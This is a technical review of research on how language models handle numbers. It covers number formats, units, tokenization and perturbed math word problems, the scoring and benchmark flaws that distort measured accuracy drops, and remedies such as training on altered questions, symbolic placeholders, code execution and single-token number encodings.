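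This suggests that the models read both notations adequately but failed to turn the comparison into an answer. However, Yuchi and colleagues had trained the probes for this exact task, while the models saw only one worked example. Llama-2-7b and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number. After training on such questions, the seven models' average rose from 57.33% to 91.61%. GPT-4.1 scored 94.19% without this training, so the weakness is much smaller in at least one larger model.

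To compare quantities in different units, a model has to account for both the number and the size of the unit. It could compare 110 cm with 1.2 m by converting the first length to 1.1 m. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) found that a cruder method fits the behaviour of seven Qwen and Olmo models better than conversion does. The models seem to weigh which number is larger against which unit is larger.

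The exact comparison has two parts on a logarithmic scale:

(log₁₀ 110 − log₁₀ 1.2) + (log₁₀ 0.01 − log₁₀ 1) ≈ 1.96 − 2 = −0.04

Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m means weighing the difference in numbers, which favours 110 cm, against the difference in units, which favours 1.2 m. The difference in units is slightly larger, so 1.2 m is longer. A model that weighs the two only roughly will do well when the lengths are far apart but make mistakes when the differences nearly cancel.

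The models did make more mistakes on such close comparisons. Sasaki and colleagues also tried to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base preferred one answer when the lengths differed by a factor of less than about 1.6. The true difference explained only 2.2% of the variation in its preference, while two simpler cues, which number was larger and which unit was larger, together explained 76.3%. Altering the parts of the activations linked to these cues also changed the answers more predictably than altering the parts linked to the converted lengths.

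Sasaki and colleagues compare this with the argument by Nikankin and colleagues (2025) that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" (many partly reliable rules instead of one exact procedure). A model that handles numbers and units separately could also produce an answer like Mistral Small 4's "3630 meters". But Sasaki and colleagues tested different models, and only on short comparisons where the models could not write out their working.

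### Numbers in text embeddings

Some systems have to find a relevant passage before they can answer a question. Many of them use text embeddings, which represent a whole sentence as one list of numbers, and choose the passage whose list is closest to the question's. If the embedding doesn't preserve a number that appears in the text, the system may retrieve the wrong passage.

*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 financial questions, each in 18 number formats. For example, "Who owns over 15% of the company?" should be closer to "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" than to the same sentence with 5%. On average, the models chose correctly only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best result in any format was 74.2%, by NV-Embed-v2 on numbers such as 0.8. With four-digit whole numbers, the average was no better than guessing.

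Most of the models did slightly better with "twenty-four" than with "24". Deng and colleagues suggest this is because number words are more often whole tokens, while longer numbers in digits are split. But accuracy was low with both forms, so splitting can't be the main problem.

The rest of the sentence seems to make the number harder for the models to pick out. They generally did better when Deng and colleagues removed the financial details, so that a question about expensive stocks asked only which number is above 200. These models compress a whole sentence into a single vector, which a chatbot solving a word problem doesn't have to do, so the results are better evidence about searching for numbers than about calculating with them.

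### Practice with common formats and problems

Models may also do better with formats and problems that were common in their training text. Singh and Strouse cite two earlier results that support this. Razeghi and colleagues (2022) found that how well GPT-J did arithmetic depended on how often the terms appeared in its training text. McCoy and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better at the formula for converting Fahrenheit to Celsius than at similar but less common formulas.

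Reliance on remembered problems can't fully explain these errors. Levy and Geva point out that Llama 3 8B correctly adds seven two-digit numbers about half the time, although there are roughly 10¹⁴ such problems, far too many to have all appeared in training. Deng and colleagues found that embedding models didn't consistently handle common numbers better than rarer ones, although they could only estimate how common each number was.

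Familiarity and tokenization are hard to separate because a rare format often splits into more tokens, so a good test changes one and keeps the other fixed. Zheng and colleagues kept the text the same but used a digit grouping that was absent from training. If only familiarity mattered, Llama's accuracy should have fallen, but it nearly doubled. Singh and Strouse kept the helpful grouping but separated the groups with "#", which people rarely put in numbers, and GPT-3.5 still did well. So grouping matters more than familiarity for long sums.

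Word problems provide better evidence for familiarity. When Sivakumar and Moosavi trained FLAN-large on problems written in digits, ".0" after a number stopped being a weakness and number words became one. The tokenizer presumably didn't change, so tokenization can't explain the reversal. In a model such as Llama 3, tokenization also can't explain an error that appears when 236 replaces 192, because each number is a single token. Familiarity with the original problem could explain that error, but so could harder arithmetic.

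Performance can depend on the content even when the number of tokens is the same. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka, 2026) tested four models on counting the items in lists of cities, chemicals, phone numbers and other things. o3's accuracy differed by about 41 percentage points between its best and worst categories. When the lists had equal numbers of tokens instead of equal numbers of items, every model still had a gap of more than 25 points.

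Additional training on unrelated data changed which categories caused errors, which suggests that the gaps depend on what a model has learned. The test involved counting things rather than reading rewritten numbers. Researchers could run a similar control on rewritten numbers by comparing a common format with a rare one that produces the same number of tokens.

A more decisive experiment would be to train the same model on the same text with different tokenizers. Singh and Strouse call for this but note that it would be expensive. Fu and colleagues did something similar on a small scale by training models only on addition. The models developed circular representations when numbers took up several tokens, but when each number was a single token, the outcome depended on the training algorithm. Tokenization can therefore affect how a model learns to represent numbers, so the proposed causes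 aren't fully independent.

### How a small difference grows

Han and colleagues looked for the point inside a model where a change to the question starts to cause an error. They used 677 GSM8K problems, changing the names in 341 and the number format in 336, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". The table shows their main results for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
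|---|---|---|---|
| Flips with new names | 27.3% | 23.5% | 18.2% |
| Flips with new number formats | 63.1% | 43.8% | 39.6% |
| Average first layer with a different prediction, flipped pairs | 9.1 | 13.0 | 17.2 |
| Average first layer with a different prediction, other pairs | 11.6 | 14.7 | 19.5 |
| Failures restored by patching | 3 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Failures restored by the best repair | 16 of 305 | 27 of 222 | 14 of 195 |

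The predictions in the table come from the logit lens. A model normally predicts the next token only after its last layer. The logit lens applies that prediction step to the output of an earlier layer, to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. In flipped pairs, the predictions for the original and changed questions first differed about two layers earlier than in other pairs.

The difference between the two predictions also grew. At layer 4 of Mistral, it was about 1.7 times as large in flipped pairs as in stable ones, and by the last layer it was 9.9 times as large. Some of this growth is inevitable, because a pair with two different answers has to end in different predictions. The growth also wasn't steady, since in Qwen's flipped pairs the difference increased at only half of the steps from one layer to the next.

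Activation patching tests whether a particular part of a model causes an error. Han and colleagues saved the model's activations on the original question, then ran the model on the changed question. During the second run, they used the saved activations to replace those of the changed tokens at one layer. If this restored the right answer, they could trace the failure to that layer. They conclude that failures in Llama-3 pass through a narrow path that patching can block, while failures in Mistral and Qwen spread along many paths.

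Another of their tests makes this conclusion less certain. Han and colleagues switched off parts of the model one layer at a time and counted a failure as restored if doing so at any layer corrected the answer. In Qwen, where patching had restored nothing, switching off one of the two main parts of a layer restored 29 of 60 failures. If removing part of a model can correct an answer, that answer may already have been unstable.

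Han and colleagues also tried to repair the models. One method, steering, adds the average difference between the activations for original and changed questions. Another retrains only a few layers, and a third edits selected weights directly. The best repair recovered 12.2% of failures in Llama-3, 7.2% in Qwen and 5.2% in Mistral, while editing weights made Qwen slightly worse. The repairs worked best in Llama-3, which fits the patching results, but this could be a coincidence because there was only one model for each type of failure. Even in Llama-3, the repairs recovered far fewer failures than patching, which has the advantage of using activations from the original question.

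The flip rates are doubtful. Mistral's 305 flips are 45.1% of all 677 pairs, so the rates include pairs where the original answer was wrong. Since every flip starts from a right answer, Mistral must have solved at least 63.1% of the originals to flip on 63.1% of the problems with new number formats. Han and colleagues don't report how many it solved.

Mistral models of similar size, though possibly different versions, scored lower in other tests. One solved 42.07% of the unaltered GSM8K problems in Abedin and colleagues' punctuation tests, and another solved 62% of the 250 original problems that Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga used. Even if Mistral had solved 75% of the originals here, it would have failed 84% of those after a change as small as "$5" to "5 dollars".

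Qwen's flip rate of 39.6% is possible but surprisingly high. If Qwen solved 87.3% of the original problems, as it did on GSM8K in the tests by Zheng and colleagues, that flip rate would mean its accuracy fell by at least 27 percentage points. Splitting the whole problem into single characters lowered the same model's accuracy by only 8.5 points.

Errors in the rewritten questions or in the scoring could have inflated the rates. The models had to put their final answer after a set marker, so a correct answer in the wrong place may have counted as a failure. Any such errors would also affect the results of the patching tests, which Han and colleagues ran on the first 60 flips from each model. They don't report how many answers changed from wrong to right, which would help show how unstable the answers were.

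## How much of a measured drop is a real failure?

Some measured drops come almost entirely from flaws in the test. In Atta-Duncan's experiment, GPT-OSS-20B seemed to lose 98.0 percentage points when the numbers were in scientific notation, but correcting the scoring reduced the loss to 0.9 points. Drops can also be misleading when researchers compare equations instead of answers, start from problems a model has already solved, use too few problems, or introduce mistakes into the questions.

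### When the scoring program can't read the answer

Atta-Duncan asked the models to end their answers with the word "FINAL", a number and a unit, but the prompt didn't specify how to write the number. The scoring program could read "14940", "14,940" and "1.494e4", but not "1.494 x 10^4". Models often used that last form when the question was in scientific notation, so the program marked those answers wrong even when they were correct.

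The correction removes formatting marks such as asterisks, ignores whether "FINAL" is in capitals, and converts "x 10^4" into a form the program can read. It then runs the same program again. The table shows its effect on the 1,000 problems in scientific notation.

| System | Original scoring | Corrected scoring | Responses that hit the length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, 4-bit | 34.7% | 98.5% | 13 |
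| Qwen3.5-9B, 4-bit | 14.5% | 90.2% | 85 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 8-bit | 22.6% | 88.6% | 110 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.7% | 98.8% | 0 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.5% | 99.6% | 0 |

Mistral went from last place to first. The original drops were highly significant, with a p-value below 10⁻²⁹⁰ for GPT-OSS, but a significance test that rules out chance can't detect that the scoring program is misreading answers.

The same correction left Mistral's score on converted units at 69.9%, because those answers had the wrong value, not just an unusual format. A looser correction could have hidden these errors. For example, one that ignored the decimal point and any final zeros would accept "3630 meters" when the right answer is 36.3 metres.

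Responses that hit the length limit are harder to score fairly. Counting them as wrong makes sense for someone who has to use that limit. Leaving them out raises the score of the 8-bit version of Qwen3.5-9B to 99.6%, but it ignores the problems on which the model wrote the most, which may also be the hardest. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a study of errors on GSM8K and a harder mathematics set, leaves out 1,682 of 63,876 responses because they were cut off or otherwise impossible to score, and limits its conclusions to the rest. In a perturbation test, leaving out such responses can hide a real effect if the changed questions make models write more.

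### When a different equation gives the right value

Equation accuracy makes some harmless changes look severe, because a solver that writes 8 + 12 instead of the reference 12 + 8 counts as wrong. In 2022 tests by Xu and colleagues, rearranging the sentences lowered T5's equation accuracy by 34.43 points but its answer accuracy by only 5.74. Attaching ".0" to numbers reduced equation accuracy by 37.70 points and answer accuracy by 11.48.

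| Reference equation | Solver's equation | Same equation as written? | Same value? | Sound method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 8 | 8 + 12 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 105 + 698 | 105.0 + 698.0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 126 − 81 | 81 − 126 | No | No | No |
| 2 + 2 | 2 × 2 | No | Yes | No |

On the 122 original problems, T5 reached the right answer with an equation that differed from the reference 6 times. This rose to 41 times when the sentences were reordered and 38 times when ".0" was added to the numbers. Reordering the sentences also reduced the other three solvers' equation accuracy by 28 to 34 points, but their answer accuracy by only 4 to 7 points.

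Answer accuracy is therefore the better measure of harm, although the last row of the table shows that a wrong method can still produce the right answer. A program can catch most such cases by substituting other numbers into both equations. With 3 and 5, addition gives 8 and multiplication gives 15, whereas 12 + 8 and 8 + 12 remain equal whatever numbers replace 12 and 8.

### When the test starts from solved problems

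If a model has a 90% chance of solving each problem in a set and a researcher keeps only the problems it solved, its score on them is 100% by definition. If the researcher then asks the same questions again, the model will solve about 90% of them, so its score will seem to drop by ten points although neither the model nor the questions have changed.

At 90% accuracy, this effect can lower the score by at most ten points. A problem that the model solves with probability *p* has a chance *p* of entering the set and the same chance of being solved again, so the expected score on the second attempt is the average of *p*² divided by the average of *p*. The table applies this formula to three models that all average 90%.

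| How the model's chances vary | Score when its solved problems are asked again | Apparent drop |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every problem | 90.0% | 10.0 points |
| 100% on half the problems, 80% on the other half | 91.1% | 8.9 points |
| 100% on nine problems in ten, 0% on the tenth | 100% | None |

Real models probably fall in between, because they tend to succeed repeatedly on the same questions. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) compared how consistently models answered altered prompts with the consistency expected by chance. Models beat the chance level by an average of 43.4% on an easy set of film reviews and 62.9% on an easy set of yes-or-no questions.

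Selection could explain part of the drop reported in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, where GPT-OSS-120B lost 12.16 points after the numbers in GSM8K problems were automatically replaced. The model had solved 94.25% of the original problems, so selection could account for at most 5.75 of those points, assuming that the problems that survived the audit were typical. At least 6.4 points must then have another cause, such as the new numbers or faulty questions.

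One can control for this effect by asking the original questions again under the same conditions and measuring the drop from the second score. Asking both versions many times is better still. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) collected 30 answers to each original high-school statistics prompt and 30 to each version with added context, from 26 models. The differences centred near zero for every model, so the added context had no consistent effect on average, though it may have helped on some questions and hurt on others.

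If a model is set to give the same answer every time, repeating the question doesn't work as a control, and the comparison needs a harmless rewording that leaves the numbers alone. Atta-Duncan made this kind of comparison on 120 problems. Five systems each answered three versions of every problem under two settings, giving 1,200 sets of three answers. The three answers disagreed in 15 sets when only the wording differed and in 122 when the numbers appeared in different forms or units. Rewriting the numbers therefore had a much larger effect than rewording alone.

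Testing many perturbations and reporting the worst one creates a similar bias. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) describes a challenge that uses only problems a model originally answers with 100% accuracy, then takes the model's largest drop across seven kinds of rewriting. The model counts as "robust" on a problem if this drop is at most 10 points, and its success counts as "spurious" if the drop is 25 points or more.

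Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each version, so that no rewriting affects it, and each kind of rewriting gets ten attempts. Any given kind has a 7% chance of showing a drop of at least 25 points, but with seven kinds, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. More attempts would make these false alarms rarer.

### Could the drop be chance?

A test that uses the same problems before and after a change can detect smaller effects than one that uses two separate sets, because the difficulty of the problems stays the same. The usual method, McNemar's test, compares how many problems went from right to wrong with how many went from wrong to right, and leaves out those with the same result both times. If the change has no effect, each problem whose result changed is equally likely to have gone either way.

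When Atta-Duncan wrote decimals as percentages, the 4-bit version of Qwen3.5-9B went from right to wrong on 21 problems and from wrong to right on 7. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 1.3% of the time. Testing five formats for each system makes a chance result more likely, and adjusting for this raises the figure to 3.8%. The drop in accuracy is probably real, but it is only 1.4 percentage points.

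T5 solved seven fewer of 122 problems when Xu and colleagues rearranged the sentences. Whether chance could explain that drop depends on how many individual answers changed. If T5 got seven problems newly wrong and none newly right, the p-value is 0.016, below the usual threshold of 0.05. If it got 14 newly wrong and seven newly right, the p-value is 0.19, and chance is a reasonable explanation. The published tables give only the totals, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth. Chance is a much less likely explanation for T5's larger drops, and the 54-problem drop from insertions such as "(not 30)" is far too large to be chance.

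McNemar's test also doesn't measure how much the results would change if researchers trained the system again. Graph2Tree's equation accuracy fell 33.33 points when sentences were rearranged if it had been trained with a batch size of 32, but only 13.11 points with a batch size of 128. Its accuracy on the original problems changed much less, from 66.94% to 71.31%. To draw conclusions about a type of system, researchers need to train several copies of it.

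### When the question or the stored answer is wrong

GSM8K itself contains faulty questions. Vendrow and colleagues found one in which ten stalls hold 20 cows each and a farmer divides 40 new cows among "the twenty stalls". The story contradicts itself, so the question has no correct answer.

Vendrow and colleagues gave 300 GSM8K questions to several leading models and read every question that at least one model got wrong. Their table lists 26 badly written questions and one wrong stored answer, or 9% of the sample, although their introduction gives 5%. Both figures are higher than the error rates that developers reported for their best models. The true rate could be higher still, because this method misses any faulty question on which every model matched the stored answer. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) found invalid GSM8K questions that Vendrow and colleagues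 had missed, including some with unclear timing or units.

*KisMATH* (2025) reports a lower rate, about 2%, with 11 wrong stored answers and 9 ambiguous questions among 1,000 GSM8K test problems. But it checked only the problems where the answer from a single model, o3, did not match the stored one, which probably explains much of the difference.

New versions of GSM8K can inherit these faults. GSM-MC turns the problems into multiple-choice questions but keeps the stored answers. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traced one wrong answer in GSM-MC to a GSM8K solution that treats a girl named Nancy as eating one apple a day. Another question contains an ambiguous phrase about "twice the cost". Of 134 models, 107, including all the strongest reasoning models, chose the more natural reading and were marked wrong.

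Adapting the questions can also add faults. GSM8K-Zero rewrites GSM8K problems so that they need no calculation. *Over-Reasoning and Redundant Calculation of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a manual check of 250 GSM8K-Zero questions. About 11% of the questions that ChatGPT had answered correctly were invalid, compared with about 30% of those it had answered incorrectly. An estimated 14.8% of the whole set is invalid. Faulty questions are therefore overrepresented among apparent failures, where they distort the results most.

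A fault inherited from the original question affects a measured drop differently from one introduced by the change. If the stored answer is wrong for both versions, a model that reasons correctly fails both, and the drop stays the same. If only the changed version is faulty, the fault looks like a failure by the model. For example, a program could change a story about a shop that sells 50 of its 192 pens so that the shop sells 200 of them. Starting from solved problems removes most inherited faults but doesn't prevent new ones.

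GPT-OSS failed 89 of the 732 rewritten GSM8K problems in the tests by Barker and colleagues. One person could read all 89 in a day to check for faults introduced by the rewriting. If 20 were faulty, removing them would shrink the drop from 12.16 points to about 9.7.

### What is known about the strongest models of late 2026?

Google DeepMind's reliability test, released on 24 November 2026, covers current leading models but contains very little arithmetic. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 easy questions, many about images. The questions form 136 groups of four. Each group has an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

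The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. A stricter score counts a group of questions only if a model is consistently right across repeated attempts and variations. The five averaged 85.8% on this score, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. When one success in four attempts was enough, all five reached 100%, so their failures were lapses on tasks they could do. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first with 92.4%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

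Under the strict score, a model can miss a group because it fails one variation every time or because it occasionally slips on any question. Only the first is sensitivity to a change in the question. An original question qualified for the exam only if at least one of five older models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. If each model had a 97% chance of answering correctly on each attempt, about 46% of questions would qualify through chance slips alone. Barker and colleagues selected for success, but this exam selects for failure, so its scores don't estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general.

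The exam is also a weak test of numeracy. Only 12 of the 544 questions, in three groups, test general arithmetic, and 73% of all wrong answers were on visual perception. Kelly and colleagues didn't set out to test whether a model treats "192" and "one hundred and ninety-two" alike.

There are no results for the newest leading models (GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon) in Atta-Duncan's test of rewritten numbers, Reddy and colleagues' tests of separators and scripts, or the tests of replaced numbers in *MGSM-Pro* and by Barker and colleagues. The nearest evidence comes from their predecessors, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which lost about 4 points each on English problems with new numbers in *MGSM-Pro*. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, from November 2026, also omits the newest models, covering only GPT-OSS-120B and four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

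## What makes systems more robust?

No remedy tested so far protects against every kind of numeracy failure. Training on altered questions helps most when the test questions are altered in the same way. Having a program carry out the model's plan removes calculation errors, but the model can still misread numbers or choose the wrong operations. Worked examples in the prompt help with unfamiliar separators. Repairs inside the model have fixed few failures.

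### Training on perturbed questions

The obvious remedy for a system confused by number words is to train it on questions that contain them. Xu and colleagues tried this in their "Defense" setting, altering the training questions by the same rule as the test questions. The table shows the difference from the original answer accuracy in percentage points, first without this training and then with it. The first four results columns cover word problems.

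| Perturbation | T5 | BART | GPT-2 | Graph2Tree | BART, DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number words | −18.9 → −13.9 | −27.1 → −24.6 | −12.3 → +2.5 | −7.4 → −7.4 | −14.7 → −1.8 |
| ".0" | −11.5 → −12.3 | −15.6 → −6.6 | −10.7 → +4.1 | +1.1 → +1.9 | −11.1 → −1.0 |
| Random decimal | −36.9 → −14.8 | −21.3 → −4.9 | −9.0 → +4.1 | +0.6 → +0.3 | – |
| Larger numbers | −14.8 → −20.5 | −18.0 → −9.8 | −13.1 → −9.0 | −6.6 → −6.0 | – |
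| "(not 30)" | −44.3 → −16.4 | −29.5 → −7.4 | −11.5 → 0.0 | −33.9 → +1.1 | −13.3 → −1.8 |
| Extra sentence | −27.9 → +1.6 | −45.9 → −4.1 | −28.7 → −18.0 | −54.6 → −17.8 | −11.7 → −10.4 |

On word problems, the extra sentence no longer hurt T5 and barely hurt BART. Insertions such as "(not 30)" no longer lowered Graph2Tree's score. Other losses barely changed. BART still lost 24.6 points when numbers in word problems were written as words, and an extra sentence lowered scores on DROP almost as much as before.

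T5 did worse on larger numbers after training on them. The difference is seven problems out of 122, so it may be due to chance. This perturbation can also create nonsensical subtraction stories, which may have been poor training material.

Xu and colleagues conclude that most scores stayed more than 10% below the original. However, only 19 of their 42 answer-accuracy results are more than 10% below it in relative terms, and only 10 are more than 10 percentage points below it.

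This setting is easy, though, because the training and test questions follow the same rule. A system can learn to ignore any number after "not" without learning to judge which numbers are relevant. On tables, TagOps scored 14.29 points below its original accuracy when questions were reworded to need a different operation, and 13.64 points above it after training on such questions. The rewording followed fixed templates, which TagOps had probably learned to recognise.

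Xu and colleagues didn't test whether training on one perturbation helps with another. It may not help, since FLAN-large became slightly worse at number words after Sivakumar and Moosavi trained it on problems written in digits.

### Training with new numbers

In *AdaR*, Lai, Geng and colleagues (2025) used code to change the numbers in solved problems, then trained models on the new versions. A language model first turns each problem into a template and a short program. For the pens problem, the template would be "A shop packs *x* pens equally into *y* boxes", and the program would divide *x* by *y*. Ordinary code then draws new numbers, each up to six times the original, and runs the program to get the new answer. With 600 pens and 10 boxes, the answer is 60.

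The program has to reproduce the answer to the original problem, and another model has to agree with its answer to the new one. This second check should catch impossible stories, such as one about choosing 20 items from a set of 10. It isn't fully independent, because the other model is given the program.

The training uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its attempt ends in the right answer. A memorized solution may earn the reward on the original problem but will usually fail once the numbers change. Lai and colleagues compared AdaR with ordinary reinforcement learning on 9,000 different problems with their original numbers. The table shows accuracy on the GSM-Symbolic problems with new names and numbers.

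| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary reinforcement learning | AdaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 74.26% | 81.34% | 89.72% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 61.70% | 74.76% | 76.56% |
| Llama3-8B | 59.98% | 67.06% | 73.96% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning already gives much of the improvement, and nearly all of it for DeepSeekMath. AdaR adds 8.4 points for Qwen, 6.9 for Llama and 1.8 for DeepSeekMath. AdaR rewords the questions as well as replacing their numbers, but leaving out the rewording changed Qwen's score by only 0.09 points, so the gain seems to come from the new numbers.

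The headline average gain of 8.50 points over a competing method across several tests applies only to Qwen. The gain was 2.7 points for DeepSeekMath and 1.5 for Llama. Qwen still scored 2.1 points lower on the new versions than on the full GSM8K test set, compared with a gap of 5.6 points after ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Replacing numbers with placeholders

Graph2Tree's placeholders seemed to protect it from changed values, but Graph2Tree differs from the language models in other ways. For a fairer comparison, Xu and colleagues trained one version of GPT-2 on ordinary numbers and another on placeholders. The table gives each version's answer accuracy on the original word problems and the change in percentage points when only the test questions are perturbed.

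| | Ordinary numbers | Placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 45.08% | 57.38% |
| ".0" | −10.66 | 0.00 |
| Random decimal | −9.02 | 0.00 |
| Larger numbers | −13.11 | 0.00 |
| Number words | −12.30 | −9.84 |
| "(not 30)" | −11.48 | −35.25 |
| Extra sentence | −28.69 | −45.90 |
| New question, different operation | −23.77 | −17.21 |
| Sentences in a new order | −7.38 | −21.31 |

The zeros are expected, because these changes don't alter the input to a model that receives only placeholders. Number words still cause losses, as they did for Graph2Tree.

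Removing the values also makes distractors harder to reject. In the fairground problem with "6 (not 30) tickets" and "8 (not 119) friends", the 8 moves from the second placeholder to the third, so a model that has learned to multiply the first two would calculate 6 × 30. The model also can't use the fact that 119 is much larger than the other numbers. The larger loss when sentences change places fits Xu and colleagues' suggestion that models without values rely more on the order of the numbers. With an extra sentence, the placeholder version solved 11.48% of the problems and the ordinary version solved 16.39%, although the placeholder version had the higher starting score.

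Xu and colleagues contradict themselves when they summarise this comparison. They write that placeholders have an advantage when only the values change, and then that placeholders do worse when the values change. Their results support the first statement. The perturbations that hurt the placeholder version more were distractors and changes in sentence order.

*AbstRaL* (Gao, Bosselut and colleagues, 2025) combines placeholders with newer models and reinforcement learning. A larger model first replaces the numbers with symbols. The trained model then breaks the problem into smaller questions, quotes the symbols needed for each, and writes the calculation in symbols. An equation solver puts the numbers back and computes the result. Training rewards the model for a right answer and gives partial credit for a calculation close to the reference.

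Gao and colleagues tested the method on GSM-Plus, which contains altered versions of all 1,319 GSM8K test problems. The "changed numbers" column averages the results for three changes: extra digits, a different type of number (such as 2.5 instead of 2), and a new number of the same length.

| Model and method | Original | Changed numbers | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, chain of thought | 42.4% | 34.8% | 22.7% |
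| Qwen2.5-0.5B, writing a program | 35.5% | 28.7% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AbstRaL | 46.7% | 46.7% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, chain of thought | 91.8% | 84.1% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, writing a program | 87.6% | 82.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AbstRaL | 89.2% | 89.1% | 82.3% |

AbstRaL almost eliminated the loss from changed numbers in both models. Distractors still lowered the smaller model's score by 10.2 points and the larger one's by 6.9, about half as much as with chain of thought. The planning seems to matter more here than the placeholders. When Gao and colleagues removed the list of smaller questions and the quoting of symbols from the training data, the 7B model's score with distractors fell to 66.8%, while its score on the original problems hardly changed. On familiar problems, the 7B model scored 2.6 points lower with AbstRaL than with chain of thought.

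### Converting numbers to one standard form

A less drastic approach standardizes how numbers are written without changing their values. Before the model receives a question, a program finds each number, works out its value from the surrounding text, and rewrites it in a single format, so that "one hundred and ninety-two", "192.0" and "1.92 × 10²" all become 192.

Researchers don't seem to have tested this conversion step on its own, but Atta-Duncan's results show the most it could achieve on that test. A perfect converter would restore every rewritten problem to its standard form. Mistral would then get every version right on 96.9% of the problems instead of 84.8%, and its trouble with centimetres would disappear because the converter would remove them.

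Real converters don't handle every way of writing a number. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, published the search pattern they use to find numbers in text. The pattern doesn't treat scientific notation as one value, because they thought the notation might matter to the meaning. It would also split "1,920" into 1 and 920, and it ignores number words.

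Ambiguous formats are harder to handle. A converter can only guess when the text doesn't show whether "4.359" follows the English or the German convention, or whether "1/2" is a half or a date. A wrong guess may do more harm than leaving the number alone, because the model receives a clear but incorrect value and cannot recover the original. A cautious converter would change only numbers whose value is clear from context and keep the original beside each new form. Even then, standardising would not help with distractors or wrong operations.

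### Letting a computer do the calculation

In Xu and colleagues' 2022 experiments, models solved far more word problems when a program did the arithmetic. When a program calculated the results of their equations, T5 and BART each solved 72.95% of the problems and GPT-2 solved 45.08%. When the same models were trained to write the result after the equation, T5 solved 2.46%, BART 9.02% and GPT-2 6.56%.

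Later models calculate much better but still make mistakes with large numbers. The error counts in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* can be used to estimate how much it would help to have a computer do the arithmetic. With numbers from 1 million to 10 million, Llama 3.2 3B solved 11.8% of the problems, but its plan was sound for 80.6%. The figures were 44.1% and 82.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 89.5% and 94.7% for GPT-4o. The second figure in each pair is slightly too high, because the translation into code also corrected numbers that the model had miscopied.

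Execution can't fix a faulty plan, though, and in most of the models faulty plans became more common as the numbers grew.

Długosz and colleagues tested code more directly. They took the eight small models whose accuracy had changed significantly on the GSM-Symbolic problems and asked each to answer with a Python function, which they then ran. Larger numbers significantly lowered the accuracy of four models with the original prompt, and of six and five models with two other prompts in ordinary language. With either of two code prompts, the effect was no longer significant for any model. When phi-2 wrote code, it also no longer lost significant accuracy on new versions of the problems, which suggests that arithmetic had been its main weakness. All eight models are now old and have fewer than 30 billion parameters.

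A computer carries out whatever calculation it receives, so it would work out 92 ÷ 4 or 192 × 4 correctly even though neither is the right calculation for the pens. Nor would it have fixed Mistral's answer, in which 11 × 330 = 3630 was correct but the unit was wrong. This is why the 7B Qwen model in the tests by Gao and colleagues, even when it wrote programs, still lost 4.8 points after numbers were changed and 12.5 after distractors were added.

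A simple check could catch some misread numbers by rejecting any equation that contains a number missing from the question. This would have caught four of the eight T5 errors that Xu and colleagues published, including the 92. It would miss an equation that wrongly uses a distractor, because that number appears in the question, and it would wrongly reject an equation that uses 12 for "a dozen".

### A single token for each number

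Models can also do hard arithmetic by writing out long chains of reasoning, but this is slow. Kreitner and colleagues tested GPT-5 on multiplications of numbers with up to 15 significant digits. It got 14.2% exactly right with minimal reasoning and 97.8% with maximum reasoning, which took an average of 8,749 tokens per problem.

Their alternative, called BitTokens, represents every number as one token. It uses the standard format in which computers store decimal numbers as 64 bits:

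*v* = (−1)^*s* × (1 + *f*) × 2^(*E* − 1023)

One bit holds the sign *s*, 11 bits hold the exponent *E*, and 52 bits hold the fraction *f*. For example, 192 is 1.5 × 2⁷, so *s* is 0, *f* is 0.5 and *E* is 1030. Each bit becomes one entry in the list of numbers that the model receives for that token. The encoding also includes the bits of the number's reciprocal, because dividing by 4 is the same as multiplying by a quarter. To output a number, the model uses an extra layer that predicts all the bits at once.

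This gives 192 and 192.0 the same representation. It also lets the model work on individual bits, for which simple methods of addition and multiplication exist.

Kreitner and colleagues trained small models with 117 million parameters on arithmetic, comparisons, sorting and ordinary web text. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers and the average number of tokens used for one multiplication, including the question.

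| Encoding | Addition | Multiplication | Division | Tokens per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of digits | 92.6% | 29.0% | 37.9% | 31.5 |
| One token per digit | 96.2% | 78.4% | 51.4% | 49.7 |
| FoNE | 76.7% | 16.4% | 13.6% | 8.3 |
| BitTokens | 97.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 7.9 |

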